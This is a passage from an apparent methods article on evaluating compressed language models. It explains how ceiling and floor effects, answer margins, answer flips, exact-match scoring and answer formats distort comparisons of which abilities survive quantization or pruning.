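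Flips were concentrated in the hard parts of the benchmark, which matters more for comparing abilities. Flip rates reached 12% to 13% on pairs written to mislead a judge and stayed in the low single digits on easy chat. Every part is a choice between two answers with the same chance level, so the format can't explain the difference. The margins probably explain it, though the subject matter differs too.

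The noise formula fits the data less well than the general idea that decisions with small margins are more likely to flip. It overestimated the flip rate in all 30 combinations of reward model and quantization method, typically by 20% to 45%. For ordinary language models used as judges, it sometimes underestimated the rate, in one case predicting 23.6% when the true rate was 37.6%. Shewale and colleagues also found that any predictor based on the margin ranked the decisions equally well by their risk of flipping. These results support using the margin to predict flips, but give little support for the formula's normal curve. Damage may mostly lower margins, as in the invented tests, or scatter them in both directions, but either way the answers to questions with small margins flip first.

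### The same problem in neuropsychology

Some people with Alzheimer's disease seem to have more trouble naming living things, such as animals, than objects. Across all kinds of brain disease, researchers have reported about five patients with this pattern for every one with the opposite pattern. Researchers judge what is abnormal by comparing patients with healthy people, who name well over 90% of the simple line drawings that most studies use.

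In one set of experiments, 18 patients and 22 healthy volunteers named 64 such drawings. The volunteers got about 96% right. Compared with them, six patients had disproportionate difficulty with living things, and none with nonliving things. The same people then named 120 colour pictures of graded difficulty, and the volunteers got about three quarters right. By the same method of comparison, 14 patients had disproportionate difficulty with nonliving things, and none with living things.

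The method counts how many standard deviations a patient falls below the healthy average. On the line drawings, the volunteers' scores had a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points for living things and 7.2 for nonliving things. A patient who named 60% of each would be about 8.3 standard deviations below normal on living things and 4.9 on nonliving things. The researchers used separate norms for men and women, so these figures are only illustrative. Equal scores can look like a selective deficit for living things because the calculation divides by the spread of the healthy scores, which a ceiling reduces.

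A ceiling hid a loss in the invented tests but exaggerated one here because the units differ. The invented tests measured loss in points, whereas here it is measured in standard deviations of the healthy scores.

The results from the harder pictures don't settle which deficit is real. Healthy women varied less in naming the nonliving things in that set than the living ones, which biases the calculation toward a nonliving deficit. A stricter test that allowed for the small number of volunteers confirmed only 10 of the 14 cases, and four of those patients scored almost at the floor. The two picture sets also differed in more than difficulty. Still, it seems clear that the choice of pictures determined the direction of the result.

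Simulations suggest that standard statistical tests offer little protection against ceiling and floor effects. Asking whether damage lowers one ability more than another means testing for an interaction. In *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, Šimkovic and Träuble (2019) simulated ceilings and floors of increasing severity and ran the usual tests on the results. Strong ceilings and floors hid real interactions. The F-test, the standard tool for this purpose, also failed to distinguish interactions from general effects in several cases, even when the ceiling or floor was mild. In the worst cases, estimates became both more biased and more certain. A Bayesian version of the t-test always moved towards "no difference" as the ceiling or floor grew stronger, which is a particular danger for anyone who wants to show that compression did no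 harm.

Liu and Wang (2020), in *t-Test and ANOVA for data with ceiling and/or floor effects*, show how much a ceiling can bias results. If true scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and 20% of people reach the top of the test, the observed mean is −0.11 and the observed variance is 0.69. Leaving those people out increases the bias, giving a mean of −0.35 and a variance of 0.58. Of the articles Liu and Wang reviewed that mentioned ceilings or floors and used analysis of variance, 70% treated the affected scores as true values.

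### Finding a ceiling and getting below it

A benchmark's reputation doesn't reliably show whether it has a ceiling problem. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) rated 29 of 60 text benchmarks as highly saturated, meaning that the five best models scored too close together to tell apart reliably. That count depends heavily on their estimate of sampling error, which treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. For example, if the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 93.5% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions, their index, which runs from 0 to 1, is about 0.81, well inside the saturated range. With the real number of questions, it would be practically zero. Changing this estimate hardly affects the order of the benchmarks, but only 18% of them stay in the same one of five bands.

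Their index also describes the strongest models available, whereas compression researchers usually damage much smaller ones. The highest Llama-3.1-8B baseline in the recalculation of Shrestha and colleagues' results was 82%, so an ordinary ceiling can't explain why that model lost more on some benchmarks than on others. The same benchmarks might be useless for a frontier model. Akhtar and colleagues give HumanEval, which compression papers still use, as an example of a test on which the top systems score almost the same. The check therefore has to use the intact score of the model being studied. Switching from multiple choice to written answers wouldn't by itself solve the problem, because Akhtar and colleagues found the two kinds of benchmark about equally saturated.

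For tests scored by option likelihood, the most informative check is a histogram of the intact model's answer margins. It takes little extra computation because the software already computes the log-probabilities. The evaluator plots a histogram for each benchmark, applies a light dose of damage, and takes the standard deviation of the changes in margin as σ. If only a few percent of the questions have margins within 2σ of zero, that dose can barely change the benchmark score, whatever the intact model's score. The histogram would also show the two clumps of margins that can hide a ceiling at 70%. Tracking the median margin as the dose rises can show damage well before the score changes.

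Raw margins are hard to compare between models. Task averages ranged from 11 to 42 in Qwen2.5-14B and from −1 to 17 in Llama-3.2-3B, so Wang and Bagci standardized the margins within each model. Comparing tasks also takes care, because log-probabilities add up over tokens, so longer options can have larger gaps. This check isn't available in the same form for written answers, which have no fixed list of alternatives.

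**Harder questions on the same ability.** Wang and Bagci's models added two, three or four two-digit numbers. Each additional number made the task more fragile in all 20 combinations of model and damage where they could compare. How robust arithmetic looks therefore depends partly on how long the sums are. In the invented test, a small amount of damage changes the score most when the score starts halfway between floor and ceiling, at 62.5% with four options or 50% with written answers. But a test that starts there reaches the floor sooner. It is better to use several levels of difficulty and to interpret each one over the doses where its score is changing. Šimkovic and Träuble similarly advise establishing the range in which a measure behaves linearly and drawing conclusions only within it.

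The evaluator can pick hard questions more safely by the number of steps in each question or by another model's results. The evaluator shouldn't select the questions that the intact model got wrong or nearly wrong, because random damage will turn some of those answers into right ones and mask part of the loss.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) widened the gaps between near-perfect models by requiring repeated correct answers. They asked 544 questions that are easy for people, six times each. A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six scores 83% on it by the ordinary measure, but the probability that four attempts drawn from the six are all correct is 5/15, or 33%. Their strictest measure requires four correct answers to each of four closely related questions, 16 in all. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single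 attempts (91.2% against 97.8%) and by 29.4 points on the strictest measure (63.0% against 92.4%).

Some of that widening is only arithmetic, because a single failure in 16 attempts makes the whole question count as failed. About half of the models' shortfall came from questions they failed every time, which a single attempt would also have caught. The other half came from questions they failed only sometimes. Those are probably the ones with small margins, and repeated attempts help to find them.

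None of these models was damaged, and requiring 16 correct answers would be too strict for most damaged models. A model that answers correctly 80% of the time, independently on each try, would pass only about 3% of the time, so the requirement would replace a ceiling effect with a floor effect. Two or three repetitions seem more sensible, with the same number for both abilities. Many compression studies also make the model choose its most probable token at every step, as Wang and Bagci did. Repeating a question then gives the same answer, so the evaluator has to vary the wording instead.

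**Faulty questions.** If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a perfect model scores 95%, and the evaluator may think there is still room above it. On the easy test with m = 2.5, such a key gives a baseline of 94.6%, which one unit of damage lowers to 90.3%. On a correctly marked test with the same baseline, the same damage would lower the score to 75.7%. Someone who didn't know about the faulty questions could easily conclude that the ability was unusually robust. The errors leave chance-corrected retention at 0.94, the same as with a correct key, but they hide the fact that the test is at its ceiling.

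Faulty questions can be very common in a first draft. After checking that people could solve their questions, Kelly and colleagues had 251 groups left. Their audit then removed 115 of these for ambiguity, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. They had deliberately collected questions that models failed, which tends to gather faulty ones, so an ordinary benchmark should have fewer. Published benchmarks can still contain them. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, many of the tasks that models often fail have tests that reject working solutions.

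The obvious place to look for benchmark errors is among the questions that the intact model gets wrong by a wide margin. The evaluator should also check a random sample of the other questions, because checking failures alone can only raise the intact model's score. The evaluator should check both benchmarks this way before anyone looks at the damaged models' scores.

### Robust because easy, or robust because separate

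An ability that a model holds with wide margins does survive more damage, even if we call the result a ceiling effect. If users ask a compressed model for the capitals of well-known countries and it still knows them, the people deploying it have nothing to correct. But the finding applies only to questions about as easy as those in the test, and only to doses up to the one tested. In the invented example, the score on the easy test looked safe at d = 1 and then fell by 47 points at a higher dose.

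A late drop on an easy test barely supports the further claim that the ability survived because it has its own mechanism in the model, which the damage left intact. The two invented tests could measure a single ability that relies on a single mechanism. Wang and Bagci's experiments included a similar case, since naming capitals and answering MMLU's knowledge questions both require recall of facts. Capitals had one of the four largest margins in every model and were among the last tasks to fail, while the MMLU questions had middling margins and failed earlier than the average task. A researcher using only one of these tests could have reported that knowledge is robust or that it is fragile, depending on the test.

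Psychologists have drawn a comparable inference about why people with more working memory do better on Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning. Several researchers argued that if storage capacity explains this link, the correlation should be stronger for harder items. When they found that it was not, they favoured control of attention as the explanation. In *The quadratic relationship between difficulty of intelligence test items and their correlations*, Smolen and Chuderski (2015) showed by mathematics and simulation that an item's correlation with working memory depends mainly on how close scores on it are to the ceiling or the floor. The correlation is highest for items of medium difficulty and lower for easier and harder ones, whichever theory is true.

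Untargeted damage gives more direct evidence about the model's machinery. Wang and Bagci added noise to the weights, zeroed random weights, silenced random neurons or removed random layers. Within a model, the tasks failed in nearly the same order each time, with a median correlation of 0.90. If the order depended on which components the damage hit, such different methods should have disturbed it more. It remains unclear whether robust abilities use more components or have more backup components.

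There is, however, a hint that the location of the damage matters. When they removed a consecutive block of late layers instead, the order agreed with the order under noise at only 0.53 and 0.54 in two models, compared with 0.86 to 0.87 between the random kinds of damage. In a third model, it did not agree at all (−0.04). This evidence is weak because only three models had enough measurable tasks, fewer than the five the plan required.

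Margins also leave over a third of the variation in the order of tasks unexplained, and separate machinery might account for some of it. To show that, a researcher would need to find a double dissociation, at the same overall loss, between two abilities with matching margins, not just matching baselines. Two kinds of damage that only reduce margins in the same way can't produce a double dissociation between such abilities.

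## How all-or-nothing scoring changes the size of a loss

Margins describe choices between listed options. When a model writes its own answer, the marking rule adds another distortion. Exact match and unit tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right, so they can make a small loss look large. On multiple-choice tests, all-or-nothing scoring can instead hide a large loss completely.

### How small errors multiply

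Suppose an answer has n tokens and the model gets each of them right with probability q, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability qⁿ. If the answer has 100 tokens and per-token accuracy falls from 0.99 to 0.97, the exact-match score falls from about 37% to 5%.

| Tokens that must be right | Exact match at 0.99 per token | Exact match at 0.97 per token | Raw retention |
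|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.98 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 73.7% | 0.82 |
| 30 | 74.0% | 40.1% | 0.54 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 4.8% | 0.13 |

Every row has the same damage per token. If damage lowers per-token accuracy from q to q′, then

retention = (q′/q)ⁿ = exp(−n × ln(q/q′)).

Wang and Bagci fitted a curve of this form to their tasks, with the task's fragility in place of the answer's length. An ability tested with 100-token answers would appear ten times as fragile as one tested with 10-token answers, even if every token were equally robust.

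Real errors are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared compressed or smaller models with larger ones that checked their text token by token. Disagreements came in clusters, and a calculation that assumed independence overestimated the share of accepted tokens for all 43 pairs of models. Clustering generally leaves more answers free of errors. If 3% of tokens are wrong but the errors come in runs of ten, a 100-token answer contains 0.3 runs on average, and about 74% of answers contain none.

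Errors that fall on the same few hard tokens in every answer have the opposite effect. Suppose the model always gets 95 of the 100 tokens right and gets each of the other five right 40% of the time. Per-token accuracy is still 0.97, but only 1% of the answers are fully correct.

Many tokens also don't have to match. On GSM8K only the final number does, so the model can word its reasoning differently and sometimes recover from a slip. The number of tokens is therefore a poor predictor of fragility, even for short answers. Wang and Bagci asked for the same answers in two formats, one inside a JSON object (a standard data format with braces and quotation marks) and the other written twice with a comma between. The JSON template has more tokens that must be exact, yet the repeated answers failed first. They tested four explanations based on the intact model's confidence in what it had to write,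 and none explained the result.

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that exact match and similar scores can produce such a jump while per-token accuracy improves smoothly. The same arithmetic applies when a model gets worse. In the layer-removal experiments of Gromov and colleagues, a graded loss rose smoothly where MMLU accuracy fell suddenly. Later studies of damaged models repeated the warning about scores but also found large losses that compounding can't explain.

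### Changed answers behind a level score

A multiple-choice answer stays right until the margin between the correct option and its strongest rival crosses zero. Suppose damage lowers the probability of the correct option from 0.90 to 0.45 and raises that of its strongest rival from 0.05 to 0.35. The margin, measured as the natural log of the ratio of the two probabilities, shrinks from 2.9 to 0.25, but the score doesn't change. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) describes a real case with LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Quantizing it to 4 bits shifted the gap between its yes and no scores further than quantizing it to 8 bits did, but only 265 of 9,000 answers changed. Both distortions make mathematics look more fragile in a study that compares multiple-choice knowledge with written mathematics.

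Accuracy can also stay level when many answers change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) quantized Llama-2 and Yi chat models with six schemes and ran seven benchmarks. Accuracy mostly moved by no more than 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which they call a flip. Only the scheme that rounded the weights to 8 bits and kept the rest of the computation at 16 bits caused almost no flips.

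Wrong answers become right about as often as right ones become wrong, even though a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one, and most models start with more right answers than wrong ones. This happens because models are less confident in their wrong answers, so those answers change more easily. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B's most probable option led the next one by 0.76 in probability when it was correct and by 0.43 when it was not. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

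Those rates alone don't quite make the gains and losses balance. If the intact model scores 60%, right answers worth 3.0 points become wrong, and wrong answers worth 5.3 points change. Accuracy falls by 1.2 points if a third of the changed wrong answers land on the correct option, and it stays level only if 57% of them do. Dutta and colleagues say the share is usually above a third because the remaining options are not equally likely. That is plausible, since the correct option is probably often the model's second choice.

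A short calculation shows why flips appear at lighter doses than lost accuracy does. Take a test with two options per question and let damage add noise to every margin, with mean zero and a small standard deviation σ. Then

flips ≈ 0.8 × ρ × σ and accuracy lost ≈ 0.5 × ρ′ × σ²,

where ρ is the density of margins at zero (how many questions lie close to a tie) and ρ′ is the slope of that density. Noise moves questions across zero from both sides, and accuracy falls only because slightly more of them start on the right side. Halving the noise halves the flips but cuts the lost accuracy to a quarter.

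The reward models that Shewale and colleagues quantized to 4 bits allow a rough check. The table shows results for one of these models, with 1.7 billion weights, on the same 2,985 pairs of answers. The last column is the loss under NF4, the mildest quantizer, scaled by the square of the flip rate.

| Quantizer | Decisions flipped | For the worse | For the better | Accuracy lost, points | Loss predicted from NF4 |
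|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF4 | 3.6% | 68 | 39 | 1.0 | – |
| GPTQ | 4.5% | 89 | 45 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| FP4 | 5.4% | 120 | 42 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Rounding to nearest | 6.2% | 142 | 43 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

The fit is decent here and worse for the billion-weight model whose 60 new errors and 59 corrections nearly cancelled. Scaling down from that model's most harmful quantizer would predict a loss of 0.8 points. Still, some independent evidence supports the assumption that compression has no preferred direction. Almeida Felicio found that where a model's two leading tokens were nearly tied, compression narrowed the gap about as often as it widened it (50.4% of the time in the median case).

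### What a flip rate can be compared with

Flip rates also depend on difficulty, as they did for the reward models, so ranking abilities by flip rate instead of accuracy would not remove its effect. Under one 4-bit scheme, Dutta and colleagues found flip rates of 8% to 16% on MMLU and 3% to 6% on PIQA, which is easier. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports that 86% to 100% of flips, depending on the quantized version, occurred on the 16.3% of questions where one intact model gave its top answer a probability below 0.7.

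Studies also differ in which changed answers they count. Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would add 20% to 40% to their figures on multiple-choice tests. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, count every changed answer. Their 6-bit and 8-bit copies of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights differed on 15.8% of answers, although their accuracies were 49.8% and 49.5% respectively. For the 1.7-billion-weight model, 9.8% of answers differed, and accuracy was again almost the same.

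Some of those changes would have happened anyway. The 8-bit copy of the smaller model already differed from the 16-bit original on 5.0% of answers. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, found that this background rate of change can be almost as large as the effect of compression. Converting an image classifier to 8 bits changed 4.07% of its decisions, correcting 102 errors and introducing 114. Two conversions that differed only in the 256 sample images used to set the rounding disagreed on 3.44% of decisions. An evaluator who reports a flip rate should also report the rate between two copies damaged to the same degree but with different random choices.

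Flip rates level off when damage is severe. Khan and T's 3-bit copy scored 24.6%, about what guessing would score, and differed from the 8-bit copy on 74.3% of answers. Random guessing among four options would differ on 75%, so more damage could hardly raise the rate. On a two-option test, that limit is 50%.

A high flip rate need not mean a worse model. Almeida Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B by two methods to the same average divergence from the original on GSM8K, which gave nearly equal rates of changed tokens. Removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other method, Wanda, raised it by 4.8. Dutta and colleagues argue that flips do predict worse conversation, because larger models with more flips scored lower on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part dialogues marked by GPT-4. Their evidence is suggestive at best, since Llama-2-70B fell from 7.43 out of 10 to between 6.80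 and 7.23, but Llama-2-13B rose from 6.52 to 6.86 under one scheme.

How much the changes matter depends on what the answers are for. Shewale and colleagues had reward models choose the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems. Across six combinations of model and quantizer, quantization changed the chosen solution for 15% to 66% of the problems but the final answer for only 3% to 10%, because many solutions reached the same answer. Most changes of solution are therefore harmless to a user who wants only the final answer.

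### Strict and content-only scoring

A written answer can also fail because of its format, so Wang and Bagci marked each answer in two ways. Strict scoring requires the right content in the exact template, while content-only scoring requires only the right content.

The difference was large for function calling, in which a model writes a command for other software to run. After four models were damaged with random noise or with Wanda, 68.4% of their new errors were format failures, and 77.4% of those failures had the right function and arguments. So about 53% of the new errors were correct calls in the wrong format.

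The task was 2.3 times as fragile under strict scoring as under content-only scoring. On the exponential curve, a dose of damage that left 80% of the content-only score would leave about 60% of the strict score.

Templates inflate some losses more than others, so strict scores are risky for comparing abilities. At doses that left about half the intact score, the strict loss was 2.0 to 2.3 times the content-only loss for answers written twice, and 1.0 to 1.8 times for JSON. The two losses agreed for bare answers. Of the failures on answers written twice, 83% broke the template, and 79% of those still contained the correct answer. A researcher who tested facts with bare answers and tool use with JSON could mistake a loss of formatting for a loss of tool use.

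Content-only scoring is sometimes too generous. On tasks without listed options, it accepted any output that contained the correct answer, even alongside a wrong one. Wang and Bagci limited outputs to 32 tokens, which left little room for this, but the same rule would be unreliable for long answers. Their main results held under content-only scoring. Different kinds of damage still made the tasks fail in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.82.

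Content-only scoring is better for claims about what knowledge a model retains. A company whose software rejects invalid JSON needs the strict score, but it should look at both, since a developer can often repair a missing bracket automatically, unlike a wrong argument.

### Losses that remain in a single token

If compounding and broken templates explained most of the loss on written answers, the loss should nearly disappear when the answer is a single token. Shrestha and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, after removing a quarter of its layers, using short sums with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. In one version, the correct digit had to be the model's most probable next token. In the other, the model wrote a free answer and a program extracted the number.

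| Qwen2.5-7B | Single token | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96% | 80% |
| Pruned | 37% | 22% |
| Pruned, then retrained | 74% | 59% |

Scores were 15 to 16 points lower for written answers than for single tokens at every stage, but most of the loss from pruning already appeared in the single-token scores. Raw retention in the pruned model was 0.39 for single tokens and 0.28 for written answers. Some of that gap may come from guessing. If a model that can't do the sums still picks one of the ten digits, the single-token floor is 10%, and chance-corrected retention falls to 0.31. The floor for written answers is less clear. Their retention stays at 0.28 with a floor of zero and falls to 0.17 with a floor of 10%. After retraining, chance-corrected retention was 0.74 for single tokens and between 0.70 and 0.74 for written answers, so by then writing the answer added little to the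 loss.

This is good evidence that pruning damaged the arithmetic itself. It still depends on a threshold, because the most probable token is either right or wrong. Shrestha and colleagues also measured the log-probability of the correct digit in Llama-3.1-8B as they removed one layer at a time. Removing some of the middle layers substantially lowered both the log-probability and the accuracy, so the loss is also visible on a graded measure.

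Shrestha and colleagues ran a similar test with brackets and got a similar result. They wrote 200 Python expressions, each missing one closing round, square or curly bracket. Qwen supplied the right bracket in 85% of cases when intact, 40% after pruning and 49.5% after retraining. They say that pruning roughly halved the accuracy. But if even a badly damaged model would choose one of the three brackets, chance accuracy is a third, and the pruned model kept only 0.13 of its accuracy above chance.

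Shrestha and colleagues also had another language model classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact Qwen and 100 from the retrained one. Extraction or formatting failures fell from 18 to 6, logic errors stayed about level (67 and 66), and calculation-only errors rose from 14 to 23. They correctly conclude that calculation accounts for a larger share of the failures after pruning, but these shares don't reflect how much more often the retrained model failed. It got 70.6% of the problems wrong, against 10.6% for the intact model.

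Multiplying the shares by these error rates gives each type of error as a percentage of all problems. Errors of logic rose from about 7% to 47%, and errors of calculation alone from 1.5% to 16%. Formatting and extraction failures rose from 2% to 4%, so they account for only about 2 of the 60 points lost. These figures are rough because they come from samples of 100, but formatting failures would have to be several times more common to explain much of the loss. The result for function calling was the opposite, so it is better to count template failures in each study than to assume a typical share.

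### Graded measures to report beside accuracy

The log-probability of the correct answer is usually the easiest graded measure to add. The evaluator feeds the reference answer to the model, computes its log-probability as in option-likelihood scoring, and divides by the answer's length. This measure can reveal weakening before any answer changes, but it depends on the wording of the reference. If a model starts to write "seven" where the reference has "7", its score falls even though it still knows the answer. The evaluator also supplies the correct preceding tokens, so the measure doesn't show how badly the model does after its own first mistake. On multiple-choice tests, evaluators should also report the answer margin, because damage can lower the probability of every option without changing their order.

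KL divergence from the intact model needs no answer key. At each token it compares the intact model's probabilities p with the damaged model's probabilities q:

KL = Σ p × log(p/q),

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. Evaluators then average it over a text. Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting it, and on MMLU it ranked their quantized models almost exactly as flips did, with a correlation of 0.98. They also warn against relying on perplexity alone, because gains on some tokens can offset losses on others.

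KL is much less suitable for comparing abilities, because texts with the same average KL can have different numbers of changed tokens, depending on how the changes are spread. For small changes, the chance that a token's top choice changes grows roughly with the square root of its KL. Suppose one text has a KL of 0.01 at every token, and another has a KL of 1 at one token in a hundred and zero elsewhere. Both average 0.01, but the second text would have about a tenth as many changed tokens. GSM8K solutions are more like the second text. For the same KL, Almeida Felicio found 1.6 to 2.6 times as many changed tokens on continuations of encyclopedia articles as on GSM8K. Ranking abilities by KL could therefore exaggerate the damage to mathematics.

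Total variation avoids most of this problem. It is the amount of probability that has moved, ½ Σ |p − q|, where p and q are the two sets of probabilities. Almeida Felicio measured it in 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models, and the share of tokens whose top choice changed was typically 1.05 times the total variation. When copies of different models were compared on different texts, KL was smaller for the copy with more changed tokens in 11% of pairs, and total variation was smaller for that copy in 1%. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a small model built to make decisions in one pass, found that total variation was a useful guide to changed decisions after rounding but a poor one after deletion. Like KL and flips, total variation measures distance from the intact model, so it can't distinguish an improvement from a loss.

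An evaluator can give partial credit by reporting the share of unit tests passed for code, or the share of correct steps for mathematics. The score then depends on how the task is divided, and the floor may no longer be zero, because a function that always returns an empty list can pass some tests. The evaluator should therefore measure the floor on wrecked models, as for multiple choice.

Template failures should be counted separately, alongside the content-only score. They are easy to detect without knowing the right answers, so Wang and Bagci tested whether a rise in them could replace a labelled test. They fitted the relation between template failures and lost content on seven models and applied it to the eighth. It explained 38% of the variation, short of the 50% they had required in advance. KL and perplexity on a fixed text did worse than predicting the average loss, so none of these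 signals can replace a set of questions with known answers.

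## Asking the same questions in several answer formats

Floors, ceilings and marking rules depend on the answer format. An evaluator can therefore avoid much of their influence by asking the same questions in several formats and comparing two abilities only within the same format.

Published comparisons often change both the ability tested and the answer format at once. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight feed-forward layers from Mistral-7B. Its average score fell only from 69.3% to 64.3% on five multiple-choice benchmarks, but from 22.3% to 0.8% on five benchmarks that required written answers. Guessing explains little of this difference, since chance-corrected retention on the multiple-choice benchmarks still averages 0.83. However, the multiple-choice benchmarks covered exam knowledge, reading and common sense,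 while three of the five written ones covered mathematics or programming. Scores also collapsed on the other two, which asked about stories and facts. This suggests that writing the answers was the problem, but the questions in those two benchmarks also differed from the multiple-choice ones.

He and colleagues trace the gap to the answer format. In its last step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with an exponential function. They found that pruning changed the scores only slightly but the probabilities much more. A multiple-choice test compares a few of these probabilities once, whereas a written answer needs many tokens, and an early mistake affects the later ones.

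The exponential can't be the whole explanation, because it never changes which token has the highest score and so makes no difference to a model that always writes its most probable token. The number of competing tokens does matter. In Qwen3-8B, the right token has to score higher than about 152,000 others when the model writes its answer, but higher than only three when it chooses among four letters.

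### Sixteen tasks in four formats

Wang and Bagci designed their experiment to separate the task from the format. They tested eight instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5 in four sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini.

Wang and Bagci applied seven kinds of damage. Four were the random kinds mentioned earlier (noise, zeroed weights, silenced neurons and removed layers). The other three were the compression methods Wanda, SparseGPT (which prunes weights and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate) and GPTQ (which quantizes weights with a similar adjustment). Because they set most doses by their effect, the amounts differ widely. Random zeroing removed at most 24% of the weights, while Wanda removed up to 75%. They ran each random kind of damage with three seeds and evaluated more than 1,100 conditions in total.

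Each of the 16 tasks had 300 questions. A program generated the questions for six tasks. Three of these involved adding two, three or four two-digit numbers, and the others were naming a capital, finding a code in a list of twelve, and copying a nonsense word. The other ten tasks came from existing benchmarks, namely SciQ's science questions, BoolQ, ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, two groups of MMLU subjects, HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and OpenBookQA.

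They posed every task in four formats:

- **Choose:** software compares the log-probabilities of two to five candidate answers, and the model writes nothing.
- **Bare answer:** the model writes the answer alone.
- **JSON:** the model writes the answer inside a small JSON object.
- **Twice:** the model writes the answer two times, with a comma between.

The prompts differ only in the final instruction, and the choosing format uses the same prompt as the bare-answer format. For each combination of task and format, Wang and Bagci estimated the fragility n from their exponential retention curve. The table gives the median fragility of each format relative to choosing. The last column shows the figures for random damage converted into retentions with the same curve.

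| Format | Random damage | Compression | Random damage, content-only scoring | Retention under random damage when choosing retains 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Bare answer | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.45 | 0.85 |
| JSON | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.64 | 0.77 |
| Twice | 8.3 | 6.5 | 1.93 | 0.42 |

Most of the extra fragility of JSON and of answers written twice comes from the template, as it did in function calling. When a damaged model failed to write an answer twice, it still gave the right bare answer to the same question 69% of the time. The reverse happened only 1% to 4% of the time. A bare answer has almost no template to break, but it is still about 1.45 times as fragile as choosing an answer, even when only the content is scored.

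That factor probably understates the difference for free answers. In eight of the tasks, the prompt listed the options and the "bare answer" was a single letter, and in BoolQ it was yes or no. Only seven tasks required an answer that the model couldn't pick from a list.

The four formats didn't reshuffle the tasks much. Wang and Bagci described the fragility of task t in format f as

log n = overall level + effect of t + effect of f + remainder.

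Across 26 combinations of model and random damage, the task and format effects together explained a median of 89% of the variation in log n (range 81% to 95%). Effects that add in log n multiply in n, so a task that is twice as fragile as another when the model chooses an answer should be about twice as fragile when it writes JSON.

The figure of 89% doesn't seem to come almost entirely from the formats, although they differ by enough, a factor of eight, that it could. Wang and Bagci estimated the task and format effects from three kinds of random damage and used them to predict log n under the fourth. The predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.85, against 0.60 for the task effects alone and 0.51 for the format effects alone. Wang and Bagci also tested whether the remainder was stable from one kind of damage to another, which would mean that damage affects particular tasks more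 in particular formats. The result fell between their two thresholds, so the question is open.

This makes comparisons within one format fairly safe and comparisons across formats risky. Suppose summarizing is twice as fragile as arithmetic in every format. If a researcher tests summarizing by multiple choice and arithmetic in JSON, their fragilities come out at 2 and 2.5, and arithmetic looks more fragile. In Wang and Bagci's data, the choice of format mattered at least as much as the choice of task. Going from choosing an answer to writing it twice reduced the average share of ability that survived by 0.42. Going from the quarter of tasks with the widest answer margins to the quarter with the narrowest reduced it by 0.33. The 0.42 figure would be much smaller without one extremely fragile format, though.

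A format can also cause errors in an undamaged model. In an early trial, the intact Mistral-7B gave the right content for only 25% of two-number sums when it had to write the answer twice. In another, the instruction "write the number twice" produced answers such as "28, 75", which repeat numbers from the question, so Wang and Bagci reworded it. It helps to try every format on the intact model first and drop those in which it can't do the task.

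Scores also depend on how software extracts the answer from a longer text. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared extraction methods on eight intact models with up to 8 billion weights, using a corrected subset of MMLU. When the models reasoned before answering, a set of text patterns found no answer in 8.2% of the outputs and gave an average score of 57.6%, while a language model trained to extract answers gave 60.3%. When the prompt fixed the form of the answer, the patterns missed only 0.6%, and the two methods gave 57.7% and 58.0%. Reasoning therefore appeared to add about two points with the trained extractor but almost nothing with the patterns. Damaged models probably deviate from the expected patterns more often, which would make their losses look larger.

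### Which floor to subtract when the model writes an option

Wang and Bagci also subtracted 1/k when the model itself wrote a listed option or a yes or no. They later repeated their main analyses with a floor of zero for everything the model wrote. The tasks kept their shared order, but choosing was more robust than the bare answer in only five of the eight models, below the minimum of seven they had set before running the analysis. With the original floors and content-only scoring, it was more robust in all eight.

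The choice of floor can make one answer format look more robust than another even when their scores are identical. Suppose a model scores 85% on a four-option test before damage and 40% afterwards, both when it chooses an option and when it writes a letter. With a floor of 25% in both formats, retention is 0.25 in both. If the floor for written letters is zero, their retention rises to 0.47, because correct guesses are counted as ability. The zero floor affected nine of the 16 tasks, in which the model could guess from listed options or between yes and no.

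A floor of 1/k can also be too high, as the LLaMA-30B result showed. Liu and colleagues tested four 2-bit LLaMA models on MMLU without worked examples, and all four scored below 10%.

The share of valid answers offers a better estimate. Suppose a share v of the outputs names one of the k options, the model always gives a valid answer when it knows the right one, and its other valid answers are guesses. If its score is s, the share it knows is

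p = (s − v/k) / (1 − 1/k).

In the example, if all the damaged model's outputs are valid, retention is 0.25 as before. If only 60% are valid, it is 0.42. This method also requires counting the valid outputs, but it avoids a choice between 1/k and zero as the chance level.

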